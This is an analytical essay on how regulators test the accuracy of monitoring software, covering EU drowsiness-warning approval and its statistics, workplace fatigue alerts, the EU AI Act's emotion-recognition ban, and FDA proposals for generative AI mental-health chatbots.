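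To pass, a system must have an average sensitivity across participants above 40%, or 35% if tested on an open road. It can also pass if the lower end of a 90% confidence interval for sensitivity is above 20%, or 17.5% on an open road. Both thresholds rise slightly if the drowsiness ratings are more than 15 minutes apart. The Commission said it had set the requirements at a "realistic and attainable" level because the measurement is indirect, drowsiness affects people differently and the technology was relatively immature.

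The Commission preferred the second option because it was supposed to ensure that systems work equally well for all drivers. But a manufacturer can ignore that option and meet the requirement using the average alone. If each of ten participants has one drowsy episode and the system catches five, the average is 50%, even though half of the drivers got no warning. The second option may also be easier to meet in a large test. If the interval is calculated in the usual way for an average, a system that detected drowsiness in 30 of 100 drivers would have a lower limit of about 22% and would pass.

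The regulation prevents manufacturers from leaving out participants with unfavourable results. However, it does not require them to register the test in advance, disclose earlier attempts, or have an outside firm hold the data, as one did in the IDx-DR trial.

Self-ratings are also a weak reference standard. Optalert, a company that sells a rival measure based on eyelid movements, objects that very drowsy people cannot judge their own state and that asking them to rate it every five minutes wakes them up. Optalert has a commercial interest, but both objections are plausible. The regulation allows alternatives that avoid these problems, such as recordings of brain activity or ratings by at least three sleep experts who watch video of the driver. But a manufacturer that uses an alternative must show that it is equivalent to the Karolinska scale, which is itself a self-rating, so some of the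 same uncertainty remains.

Finally, the technical service must review the maker's report and look for statistical anomalies, and it may examine the raw data from drives it selects. It must also carry out at least one test in the vehicle, using a procedure the maker has proposed. The vehicle passes as soon as it gives a warning, and if it gives none, the technical service may try twice more. A pass shows that the warning can go off, but the evidence of how often it goes off for drowsy drivers comes from the maker.

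### How little ten events can prove

Suppose a system gives a warning in five of ten drowsy episodes, one per driver. Its measured sensitivity is 50%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 81%. The ends of this interval come from the binomial formula. If the true sensitivity is p, the chance of detecting exactly k of n episodes is:

P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Detecting five of ten episodes is reasonably compatible with any true sensitivity between 19% and 81%. A system with a true sensitivity of 19% would detect five or more only about 2.5% of the time, and one with a true sensitivity of 81% would detect five or fewer about as rarely. The same formula gives the chance that a system passes a test with ten episodes, which requires detecting at least five in a simulator or at least four on an open road.

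| True sensitivity | Chance of passing in a simulator | Chance of passing on an open road |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 12% |
| 30% | 15% | 35% |
| 40% | 37% | 62% |
| 50% | 62% | 83% |
| 60% | 83% | 95% |

A system that misses 70% of drowsy drivers therefore has about a one in three chance of passing on an open road. A good system can also fail such a small test. One that detects half of all episodes would fail the simulator test 38% of the time. Testing more than ten people makes a good system more likely to pass and a poor one more likely to fail, so makers of poor systems have a reason to stop at ten. Estimating a sensitivity of about 50% to within 10 percentage points would take roughly 96 independent episodes.

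### False alarms

The regulation requires makers to design the system to "avoid or minimise" errors in real driving. It defines false positives and true negatives but sets no limit on false alarms. A system that gave a warning every five minutes would have a sensitivity of 100%, because one of its warnings would always fall next to a drowsy rating. A simple timer would still fail, because the system has to analyse the driving, but software that reacted to every slight wobble could have a sensitivity almost as high.

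False alarms are likely to be common because drivers are rarely drowsy. Cox and colleagues cite a study of everyday driving in which fewer than 2% of sampled segments showed visible drowsiness. Suppose drivers are drowsy in 2% of 10,000 segments and a system has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%. It would give 100 correct warnings and 490 wrong ones, so 17% would be right. With a specificity of 99%, about half would be right.

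Cox and colleagues surveyed 3,475 owners of Subarus with the eyelid camera. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund, paid for the survey, and Subaru helped design it and sent the invitations. Of the 1,163 drivers who had received a drowsiness alert in the previous 30 days, 81% said they had at some time received one when they were not drowsy, and only 12% said they had at some time received one when about to fall asleep.

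These are percentages of drivers, so they do not mean that 81% of the alerts were wrong. Some drivers may also have been sleepier than they thought. Only 1.7% of the invited owners completed the survey, and most were over 60, an age group less likely to drive while drowsy. Even so, most of these drivers had experienced the system being wrong, or seeming to be, and few had experienced it detecting that they were about to fall asleep.

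A false drowsiness warning only irritates the driver for a moment, so a regulator can reasonably tolerate many more of them than it would false positives from a cancer test. Manufacturers also have a commercial reason to avoid annoying their customers. But irritated drivers may start to ignore the warnings, and EU law lets them mute the warnings until they next start the car. Among Subaru owners who had turned monitoring off in their settings and explained why, the most common reason was too many alerts.

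### Do the warnings prevent crashes?

A drowsiness warning only helps if the driver responds to it, ideally by stopping to rest, but the EU regulation does not require manufacturers to show that drivers respond.

The largest study of ordinary cars is *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems*, published in December 2025 by the Highway Loss Data Institute, which insurers support. It covers 11.3 million insured vehicle years (one car insured for one year) in the United States, and Mazda told the institute which cars had which features. Mazda's Driver Attention Alert uses a forward-facing camera and other information from the vehicle to check for signs of fatigue and inattention, much as an EU system might. Mazda sold the alert only with automatic braking, lane-keeping and other features, so the institute estimated claim rates for cars with the full set of features and for cars with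 the same set without the alert, comparing each with cars that had none.

| Change in the number of claims | Other features only | Other features plus Driver Attention Alert |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to the insured car | −16.2% (95% interval −24.7% to −6.8%) | −13.2% (−22.7% to −2.5%) |
| Damage to other people's property | −30% | −23% |

Cars with the alert had no fewer claims than cars without it, and possibly slightly more. The intervals overlap almost completely, so the study is not evidence that the alert causes crashes, and it is only weak evidence that the alert fails to prevent them. The insurance data did not record what caused each crash or whether the driver had switched the alert off, and the alert starts working only after about 20 minutes at 65 km/h or more. If 5% of claims involved a drowsy driver and the alert prevented a fifth of those, total claims would fall by 1%, which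 this study could not have detected. Drivers who pay for extra safety features may also differ from other drivers in ways the institute could not adjust for.

Simulator trials can isolate the effect of a warning. AutoVision News' *University of Iowa Research Sheds Light on Drowsy Driving* describes one with 72 men aged 21 to 30 who had been awake for at least 18 hours. They started at 2 am and drove for about three and a half hours on a dull, nearly empty highway. To imitate the temptation to keep going, the researchers told them they would be paid only if they finished safely and would get a bonus for arriving in under four hours. A system tracked steering and eye movements, and when it classified a driver as very drowsy, it displayed a coffee cup and advised a break. The article does not name the trial's funder.

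The drowsiness warnings did not make drivers take breaks sooner or more often. Neither these warnings nor lane departure warnings improved driving on their own, but drivers who had both left their lane less often and kept their eyes open more. This suggests that warnings can briefly rouse a tired driver at a dangerous moment, though the driver is still short of sleep. The drivers were young men who believed they had money at stake, which may have made them unusually reluctant to stop, but many real drivers also have a strong reason to get home.

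Results from commercial fleets look much better. *Safety Use Case Analysis and Likely Benefits of DMS*, by Fitzharris, Lenné and colleagues, summarizes several trials without naming their funders. Among heavy vehicle drivers, warnings in the cab reduced fatigue events by 66%, and adding real-time feedback raised the reduction to 95%. In a four-week Australian trial, 21 drivers had 55% fewer fatigue events with alarms on than with them off. In a study of 373 van drivers in Ireland, warnings reduced distraction but had little effect on fatigued driving.

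A fatigue event is a sign of drowsiness, such as a long eye closure, not a crash. If the camera that warns drivers also counts the events, the count could fall because drivers have learned to avoid triggering it. Professional drivers also know that their employer may see the results, so they may respond more strongly than private motorists. The evidence from mines is even weaker. Optalert told AutoVision News that its system reduces risk there by 88%, but the outlet did not report what the company measured or who carried out the study.

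Mike Lenné, who co-wrote the summary, is chief safety officer of Seeing Machines, which sells driver monitoring systems. The paper discloses this and states that he was not involved in the economic analysis, though he supplied cost estimates for it. The analysis assumed that monitoring and automatic interventions would be 70% effective against crashes involving distraction or drowsiness, and found that benefits would then far exceed costs. Fitzharris and colleagues acknowledge that no field trial has tested the full combination. The potential benefit is still large, because drowsiness contributed to about a quarter of 393 serious crashes that researchers investigated in the Australian state of Victoria.

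### Euro NCAP's tests and the UN regulation

Euro NCAP, a consumer programme that rates the safety of new cars, gives carmakers a reason to do more than the law requires. Its ratings are not a condition of sale, but carmakers want five stars for their advertising. In 2026 it raised the points available for driver monitoring from two to 25, according to Auto Express.

Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) gives drowsiness detection two of its 25 points. The system must detect drowsiness by the time the driver passes level 7 on the Karolinska scale, or an equivalent, and must work from 50 km/h. A warning earns only half a point. The other one and a half are for making the car's collision and lane systems react earlier when the driver is drowsy, which could help even if the driver ignores the warning. The monitoring must also work for drivers of different ages and heights,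 all six skin types on a standard scale, and a wide range of eye openings. The EU regulation requires only that test participants match the vehicle's intended drivers.

Independent testing is easiest for sleep. Under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), a test driver closes their eyes and the laboratory checks whether the car responds on time. The limit is one to two seconds for a microsleep (a very brief sleep) and three seconds for sleep. Nobody can become drowsy on demand, so Euro NCAP judges drowsiness detection from evidence the manufacturer supplies and reserves the right to investigate it in practice.

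Euro NCAP also checks for false alarms. A test driver takes every car onto public roads and records inappropriate warnings, including drowsiness alerts when the driver feels wide awake. If a feature causes serious problems for drivers, Euro NCAP may withhold or withdraw the feature's points. One wide-awake driver on a limited number of journeys will not produce a reliable false-alarm rate, and the procedure does not specify how many inappropriate warnings are too many. Even with these limits, the check goes further than the EU regulation, which contains no comparable test.

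The EU's approach is spreading. In March 2026 the UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted a regulation on drowsiness warnings based on the EU one, by 35 votes to none, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System*. Countries that apply a UN vehicle regulation accept approvals granted under it elsewhere, so a maker can use one approval in many markets. GlobalAutoRegs' *Status and entry-into-force of UN Regulation proposals* (2026) listed 20 October 2026 as the expected date for the new regulations to take effect. Australia had already submitted a paper on improving the next version, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 182*.

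### Type approval and device law compared

| | EU drowsiness type approval | US device law |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests accuracy | The maker, on at least 10 people | Usually the maker; sample size varies |
| Outside check | A technical service reviews the report and runs at least one test the maker proposed | The FDA reviews the evidence but does not usually test the device |
| Minimum accuracy | One published standard for every maker | Varies by device and is often discussed case by case |
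| False alarms | No limit | Varies; makers of eye-disease software must report specificity and predictive values |
| Accuracy after sale | No routine measurement | Required for a few devices, such as Prenosis's sepsis tool |
| Reports of harm | No specific duty for missed drowsiness | Makers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions |

A major advantage of vehicle law is that a carmaker cannot avoid review by changing how it displays or describes the system, as WHOOP did with its blood pressure feature, because the law requires the vehicle to have a drowsiness warning.

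EU vehicle law is weakest after a vehicle is sold. At periodic roadworthiness tests, inspectors can check the warning light that signals a fault and, where the vehicle allows it, whether the software is intact. Neither check shows how many drowsy drivers the system misses. General EU vehicle law requires makers to act when a vehicle presents a serious risk, but a system that gives no warning before a fatal crash may be working as approved, since the regulation accepts a sensitivity just above 40%. The maker may also never learn that the system gave no warning because, to protect privacy, the system may continuously record and keep only the data it needs to function and must operate as a closed loop.

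Crash recorders could provide some of the missing evidence without tracking everyone's driving. A proposal described by GlobalAutoRegs would make them store whether the drowsiness warning was switched on at the time of a crash. Researchers could then exclude cars whose drivers had turned it off, which the Mazda study could not do. If recorders also stored the time of the last warning, investigators could find out how often drivers fell asleep and crashed without being warned.

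### Fatigue scores at work

The EU regulation covers a warning to the driver. Employers can also buy camera systems that send fatigue alerts to a manager, who may call the driver, order a rest or start disciplinary proceedings. Guidance from NHVR, Australia's heavy vehicle regulator, offers employers templates adapted from transport companies that already use such technology. It suggests that companies choosing suitable options will have a "prima facie case" that they took all reasonable steps in using the technology.

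There is a good argument for telling the employer. A truck driver who falls asleep can kill other people, and the Iowa trial suggests that a tired driver who wants to finish a journey may ignore a warning. A manager can order a break, send a replacement or change a schedule that leaves too little time for sleep. If the driver keeps their pay, a false alarm loses the company half an hour and does the driver little harm.

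Disciplining drivers requires much better evidence. Suppose a system wrongly flags an alert driver in 1% of shifts, and the company disciplines anyone with three alerts in a year. If false alarms occur at random, a driver who was never drowsy would get 2.2 alerts on average over 220 shifts and have a 38% chance of reaching three. If the camera instead keeps misreading the same people, such as those with naturally narrow eye openings, a few drivers would get most of the false alarms and look like the most dangerous in the fleet. Apple's hypertension notification showed a similar pattern.

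Type approval limits neither the false-alarm rate nor how much accuracy varies between drivers, so it would not expose problems with either. Its sensitivity standard is also low enough that an approved system may miss more than half of cases of exhaustion, which is too many for an employer to treat the absence of an alert as proof that someone is fit to drive.

Punishing drivers for drowsiness alerts could make the alerts less useful. Drivers who expect to lose pay have a reason to block the camera, hide signs of fatigue or dispute every warning, when the safest response is to admit they are tired. A company could check for this by comparing the alerts with drivers' sleep records and with ratings by experts who watch the video without knowing whether the system gave an alert.

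A regulator could treat disciplining drivers as a separate intended use and require the maker to report false alarms per driver per year, with results for different groups of drivers. The company would also have to keep the video behind each alert so that a driver could challenge it. The EU's ban on emotion recognition at work does not cover fatigue detection, because fatigue does not legally count as an emotion.

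## Emotion recognition under the EU AI Act

EU law requires software that detects drowsy drivers in new cars to be tested for accuracy, but it generally forbids employers to use software that infers from an employee's face or voice that they are angry, however accurate it is. The ban is in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and covers workplaces and education. Global Workplace Law & Policy's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* (2025) notes that the original 2021 proposal for the Act did not include it. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities gained the power to enforce it that August, but about a year after the Act's bans took effect, none had announced any action under them, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red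 Lines under the EU AI Act*.

### What the ban covers

Article 5(1)(f), reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), prohibits selling or using AI "to infer emotions of a natural person" at work or in education, unless the system is intended for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) interpret both settings broadly. Under the guidelines, the workplace ban protects job applicants, trainees, contractors and volunteers, but not customers, and the education ban covers admissions tests. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

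The text adopted by the Council of the European Union lists emotions such as happiness, anger, shame and amusement, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also excludes simply detecting an obvious expression, so a broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile but may not use AI to infer that they are happy.

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that works from biometric data, meaning data about a person's physical or behavioural characteristics. Faces, voices, heartbeats and typing rhythm all count, even if the data could not identify anyone. The Act's ban on inferring emotions at work does not mention biometric data, but the Commission interprets it as limited to such data, for consistency with the rest of the Act. Under that interpretation, an employer may use AI to infer an employee's mood from what they write but not from how they type.

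The ban's apparent exclusion of text is a large gap. Kintsugi's former team found that a transcript revealed about as much about depression as the sound of the voice did, so an employer that switched from analysing voices to analysing emails might learn just as much about its staff. Data protection law would still apply, and a court could decide that the ban covers text.

### Three systems at work

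A monitor that warns a pilot about fatigue is outside the ban because fatigue is a physical state. If the same camera also reported that the pilot was anxious or bored, that would be emotion recognition. The European Commission accepts measuring stress or poor concentration where either poses a specific danger, such as when someone operates dangerous machines, and flying an aircraft would presumably qualify. An airline that relied on this safety exception to monitor pilots' stress could not reuse the data to judge their work. Fatigue monitoring needs no exception, so the emotion rules don't impose this limit or the exceptions' other conditions on it.

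A call centre may not use voice analysis to track its agents' anger or stress. The safety exception covers only the protection of life and health, so it does not allow such tracking to prevent fraud or keep customers happy. The call centre may analyse its customers' voices, for example to help agents deal with angry callers, but it must ensure that the software does not also score the agents. It may also use emotion recognition to train agents, provided that personnel managers never see the results and the results cannot affect appraisals or promotion. That condition will be hard to enforce where the supervisor who runs the training also writes the appraisals.

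Stress is difficult to classify because it is partly physical. The guidelines generally bar employers from using a wristband to measure anxiety from stress levels. If the wristband turned the same heart signals into a "recovery" or "fatigue" score, its maker could argue that the score describes a physical state. The guidelines warn companies not to evade the ban by calling an emotion an attitude, but they give no similar warning about physical states. As with WHOOP's blood pressure feature, legal treatment could depend largely on what the maker calls the result.

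The third example is an employer that offers its staff a voice-based depression screen. Under the guidelines, a system intended to detect depression or burnout at work "would remain prohibited", even though the purpose sounds medical. Making the screen voluntary would not exempt it, since the ban has no exception for consent. Employees might also worry about how refusing would look.

The Commission interprets the medical exception narrowly and sets several conditions:

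- Therapeutic use means use of a CE-marked medical device.
- The use must be strictly necessary and proportionate, with limits on how long it lasts and whom it covers.
- Nothing less intrusive would achieve the same purpose, judged by the medical need and not by what the employer wants.
- The employer needs safeguards, such as a written expert opinion obtained in advance, and may not use the data for anything else.

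Under the guidelines, therapeutic use requires device certification, but certification alone is not enough. An employer would still be banned from using a CE-marked depression screen to look for depression among its staff. A questionnaire would usually be less intrusive, and it falls outside the ban because it involves no biometric data. The Act also lets member states pass stricter laws that forbid even medical uses of emotion recognition at work.

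The guidelines are not entirely consistent. They state that identifying whether someone is sick is not emotion recognition, and depression is an illness. A maker could therefore argue that its product detects a disease and never infers an emotion, though the guidelines' explicit example of depression counts against this. The guidelines also allow tools that help autistic employees understand their colleagues' emotions, but don't explain whether such tools need a CE mark. They don't discuss screening that an employer pays for but whose results go only to the employee and a doctor. The ban does not apply when a doctor uses the same software on a patient during an ordinary examination.

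### The scientific case against emotion recognition

The Act's preamble expresses "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of emotion recognition systems and lists their main shortcomings as limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and four other scientists, makes the same three criticisms, and the guidelines cite it as one reason for doubt.

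Barrett and colleagues examined the evidence on whether facial movements reveal anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. People smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but how they express an emotion varies substantially between cultures, situations and even people in the same situation. The same movements can also express different emotions or none, as when someone scowls while concentrating.

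The three criticisms correspond closely to measures used for medical tests. If angry people often don't scowl, a system that infers anger from scowls has low sensitivity. If people often scowl for other reasons, the system has low specificity. If the pattern differs in another country or workplace, the system will fail external validation.

Later research supports the first criticism. In a 2021 meta-analysis, Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols found that people experiencing one of the six emotions showed its full predicted expression only about 13% of the time, or 23% if partial expressions counted. Suppose an employee is angry in 5% of 10,000 moments, and scowls in 23% of those and 5% of the rest. A camera that detected every scowl would record 115 angry scowls and 475 others, so only about one scowl in five would mean anger.

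Other evidence is more favourable. *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), by Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues, used neural networks to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries. Particular expressions tended to appear in particular settings, such as weddings or sports events, and 70% of this pattern held across 12 world regions. Faces clearly carry some information, but the networks had learned their categories from human raters, and the researchers did not ask the people in the videos what they felt. A real pattern across millions of videos can also be too weak to reveal what one employee feels at a given moment.

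Developers can respond by combining the face with voice, heart rate and information about the situation, and by comparing each person with their own usual behaviour. They can also claim less. If they describe a system as detecting "speech that most listeners would call angry", they make no claim about what the speaker feels, and investigators could use a panel of listeners as a reasonable reference standard. The panel would be a poor standard for felt anger, because listeners can only guess at it.

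To test the broader claim fairly, researchers would ask people at random moments what they were feeling and compare their answers with the system's output. The test would need to include several workplaces and cultures, and people whose expressions are often misread, such as some autistic people. Self-reports would have the same weaknesses as they do for depression. Still, a system could in principle pass, and the scientific objection to it would then be much weaker.

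### Should an accurate system be allowed?

The Act's preamble also gives a reason for the ban that does not depend on accuracy. It cites "the imbalance of power in the context of work or education" and the intrusive nature of the systems, in the passage reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm. Employees usually cannot refuse monitoring without risking their jobs, and pupils cannot refuse it at all.

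More accurate emotion recognition can be more intrusive. If 100 of a company's 1,000 employees are angry with management and would rather keep it to themselves, a more accurate system can expose more of them.

| | Sensitivity and specificity both 70% | Both 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Angry employees the system exposes | 70 | 95 |
| Other employees wrongly flagged | 270 | 45 |

A regulator that considered only accuracy would prefer the second system, and the 225 people it no longer wrongly flags would be better off. But it also reveals to management the feelings of 25 more people, who were right to consider those feelings private. Everyone on camera, angry or not, has a reason to act cheerful all day.

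Managers have always read their employees' moods, and a good manager who notices distress can help. Software differs because it can watch everyone continuously and keep a record, while a manager notices some things, forgets most of them and can be asked what they meant. To learn whether its staff are burning out, a company can run an anonymous survey, which lets people decide what to disclose.

Another reasonable objection is that a total ban prevents people from choosing a tool they would find useful. The guidelines partly address this by allowing private training, and the ban does not stop adults from using an emotion app at home. The case for letting employers offer such tools is weaker, because it can be hard to decline an offer from someone who controls your pay.

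The limits of the ban suggest that lawmakers were more concerned about imbalances of power than about inaccuracy. A shop may use emotion recognition on its customers, even though the scientific basis is no stronger there. Neither concern explains the exemption for text well, since scanning employees' emails for anger may be just as intrusive as listening to their voices.

The two objections also lead to different remedies. Evidence from a good trial could justify replacing a ban based on invalidity with a certification requirement, but it could not justify removing a ban based on coercion. It would still matter for the exceptions, because an employer could hardly call a stress monitor necessary for safety if it fails to detect dangerous stress. Lawmakers have to keep the list of bans under review. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added bans on systems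 that generate sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material, and left the ban on emotion recognition unchanged.

### Duties on the systems that remain lawful

Emotion recognition that the Act does not ban, such as a shop's system for reading customers' emotions, is classed as "high-risk". The maker must manage risks, test the system on suitable data, keep technical records, make human oversight possible and state the system's accuracy in its instructions. Unlike the EU rules on drowsiness warnings, the Act sets no minimum accuracy. Smuha explains in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that organizations that use emotion recognition must also tell the people exposed to it.

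Before selling a system, the maker has to complete a conformity assessment, the Act's procedure for showing that the system meets these requirements. For emotion recognition, the maker can do the assessment itself if it follows officially recognized technical standards in full. Otherwise it needs a notified body, as makers of most medical devices do.

Those standards are late, which is one reason the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties. The Omnibus did not postpone the duty to inform people, which has applied since 2 August 2026.

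| | Original start | Start under the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on emotion recognition at work and in education | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk duties for lawful emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

A system put on the EU market before the high-risk requirements take effect does not have to meet them unless its design later changes significantly. A company could begin selling an emotion recognition system in November 2027 and keep selling the same design for years without completing the assessment. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. US device law made a similar allowance for products on sale before May 1976.

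### Where the AI Act meets device law

AI in a medical device is high-risk if the device needs a notified body's assessment, as diagnostic software generally does. The maker follows the procedure in device law, and the notified body checks the AI Act's requirements as part of the same assessment. The Omnibus clarifies that this also applies to devices that fall under the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, which includes emotion recognition. A voice test for depression sold to clinics would therefore follow the device procedure.

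Medical device law requires clinical evidence that the product is safe and performs as intended. The AI Act adds requirements aimed at problems such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and poor transparency. Where the requirements overlap, makers can combine the paperwork. The European Commission must also specify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act duties it can relax because device law already gives equal or better protection.

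MedTech Europe, the device manufacturers' trade association, had asked for a single route through device law. In *AI Act deal lands* (2026), it complains that medical devices did not get the exemption that industrial AI did. The Omnibus gave machinery a single route, under which the Commission must write the AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

Medical devices may yet be treated similarly. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a revision of device law that would make the device rules the primary framework for AI in medical devices, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). A single set of rules would save makers money and spare notified bodies some duplicated work. It would protect patients equally well only if lawmakers carried over the AI Act requirements that device law lacks, particularly those on bias. The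 Omnibus makes equivalent protection a condition for relaxing any duty, and the same condition would be sensible for the revision.

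## Generative AI for mental health and the FDA's 2026 proposals

People tell general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT that they are thinking about suicide. A good reply depends on how much danger the person is in, so the software has to infer that from what they write. A product sold to clinics to assess that danger would probably need FDA authorization. General-purpose chatbots fall outside the certification requirement because their makers do not sell them to diagnose or treat anything.

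Most of the public evidence on how well chatbots recognize people at risk comes from the companies that make them. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, then more than a million people, have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It also reported that an updated model gave the kind of reply OpenAI wanted in 91% of over 1,000 difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. Because this score rates replies in a test that OpenAI designed, it doesn't measure what share of people at risk the model recognizes in ordinary use, or what share of other users it wrongly treats as at risk. The clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

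Some states have imposed duties outside device law. California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. California also requires operators to publish the procedure and, from July 2027, to report the number of referrals each year. Neither law sets a minimum accuracy for detecting suicidal thoughts. A low referral count could mean that few users were in danger or that the software missed them, so the count is hard to interpret without the number of missed cases. Illinois went further and barred companies from offering AI therapy unless a licensed professional conducts it.

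A product's design is evidence of its intended use, so the FDA could try to regulate general chatbots as medical devices by arguing that training a model to recognize suicide risk shows a medical purpose. But a company could then avoid regulation by removing this safety feature. A legal duty to measure and publish missed cases and false alarms would not create that incentive if it applied to chatbots with or without the feature.

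### The November 2025 meeting

The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, met on 6 November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health. According to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), the chair, Ami Bhatt, limited the discussion to products intended for mental health conditions and excluded general chatbots. At the time, the FDA had not authorized any device that used generative AI for mental health.

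Several speakers objected that the proposals left out the products people actually use. Two academics, Agnew and Ong, said many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists, and that their research had found particularly unsafe replies to messages about delusions and suicide. Sneha Dave of Generation Patient, which represents young adults with chronic conditions, wanted the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a wellness app called Ash, replied that such products can remain low-risk under the existing wellness policy. Diana Zuckerman, who heads the research group NCHR, thought the line between wellness and treatment was flawed because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis.

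The FDA asked the committee to consider a hypothetical chatbot that treats depression in adults who are not in therapy, and then several riskier versions of it.

| Version | Committee's view |
|---|---|
| On prescription, for adults with a diagnosis | Could widen access and shorten waits, but needs strong evidence and monitoring |
| Over the counter, for people already diagnosed | Conceivable only for mild depression, with evidence as strong as for supervised use |
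| Over the counter, diagnosing and treating depression by itself | Substantially riskier; would need extensive randomized trials |
| Over the counter, diagnosing and treating several conditions | The highest risk of all |
| On prescription, for people aged 21 and under | Needs large trials in young people and continuous oversight by clinicians |

The committee was cautious about the third version mainly because a diagnosis requires ruling out other illnesses, judging severity and detecting suicidal thoughts, which it said AI systems could not do reliably. Models have improved in the year since, and newer ones may well do better, but a maker would still have to show this with data on missed cases.

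For the prescription version, the committee wanted trials to compare the chatbot with something better than a waiting list and to exclude as few patients as possible. It also wanted makers to report how often the software missed a safety event, and to have clinicians supervise the chatbot at first, then gradually give it more independence. After release, it wanted makers to watch for drift and overuse and give patients and clinicians a clear way to report harm.

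The sharpest disagreement was about when to examine drift. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen said the FDA too often approves products first and looks for problems later, and that drift must be part of the review before authorization. He also warned that a company could cite the authorization in its defense when someone it had harmed sought redress. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, whose team built the therapy chatbot Therabot, thought models change too quickly for this. He thought developers should test their systems continuously and the FDA should audit that testing. Zuckerman doubted that anyone could properly evaluate a system that changes constantly, least of all an understaffed agency.

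Nobody can measure next year's drift before a product is released, so Jacobson is right that testing has to continue afterward. But in his written *Testimony to FDA’s Digital Health Advisory Committee*, Abrams (2025) asked for data on how inputs and outputs change over time, which is more practical than it sounds. A maker could run the same test conversations every night for six months before applying, to show how much its results vary without deliberate changes. It could also swap in an older or weaker model without telling the monitoring team and see how long they take to notice. The FDA would then have evidence that the monitoring works before relying on it.

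In a randomized trial of Therabot, users' symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders improved substantially. Staff watched all the messages in near real time and stepped in when needed, so the trial is evidence that a supervised chatbot can help. It provides much less evidence about how safe the same software would be without supervision.

### A suicide-risk chatbot on the FDA's two axes

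On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. The paper is not guidance, and it states that it changes no policy, sets no expectations for applications and does not address whether the agency has the legal power to adopt its ideas. Formal policy could be years away. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's earlier work on AI devices began with a discussion paper in 2019 and that the main guidance followed years later.

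Meanwhile, individual products are setting precedents. In December 2025 the FDA cleared UpDoc. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes it as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol, supervised by a clinician.

The discussion paper would judge risk by how independently the software acts, from giving information to taking action by itself, and by how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Suggesting hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy would rate low on consequences and advising someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital would rate high, although both only give information. Among software that acts by itself, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat would be less risky than ordering a clot-dissolving drug for a stroke.

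Suppose a clinic gives adults it is treating for depression a chatbot to use between appointments. The chatbot infers from each conversation whether the person is at risk of suicide, and tells anyone it flags to call a crisis line. A wrong inference could lead to a death, so the chatbot is at the severe end of the second axis. Its position on the first axis depends on what it does with the inference.

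| Level of independence | What the chatbot would do |
|---|---|
| Gives information without directing action | Shows a clinician a risk score and the messages behind it |
| Directs action | Tells the user to call a crisis line now |
| Acts under supervision | Drafts a request for an emergency visit, which a clinician approves |
| Acts autonomously | Requests the visit itself |

The example is on the second level. Adding a line such as "talk to your doctor" would not move it to the first, because the FDA would judge how directive the output is in substance. The agency would also consider how a whole conversation might develop, since one that starts with general information about low mood can end in instructions. It might rate the chatbot as riskier because patients use it directly. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical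 Devices* (2026), the reasoning is that patients may be less able than professionals to tell whether an output is reliable.

Unnecessary escalation counts as harm too. Suppose 100,000 people use the chatbot in a week and 150 of them are at risk, the same share as in OpenAI's estimate. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, the chatbot would refer 135 of the people at risk to the crisis line and miss 15. It would also refer about 1,000 people who were not at risk, so only 12% of its referrals would be correct. An unneeded suggestion to call a crisis line does limited damage, though some users may stop confiding in the chatbot and crisis lines have limited staff. If the chatbot sent emergency responders to the user's home each time, about 1,000 visits a week would be unnecessary.

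According to Covington, the paper does not explain which functions are devices, what evidence the FDA would expect at each position on the grid, or how the positions relate to classes I, II and III. The maker of this chatbot can therefore work out that it is high-risk, but not what evidence the FDA would expect.

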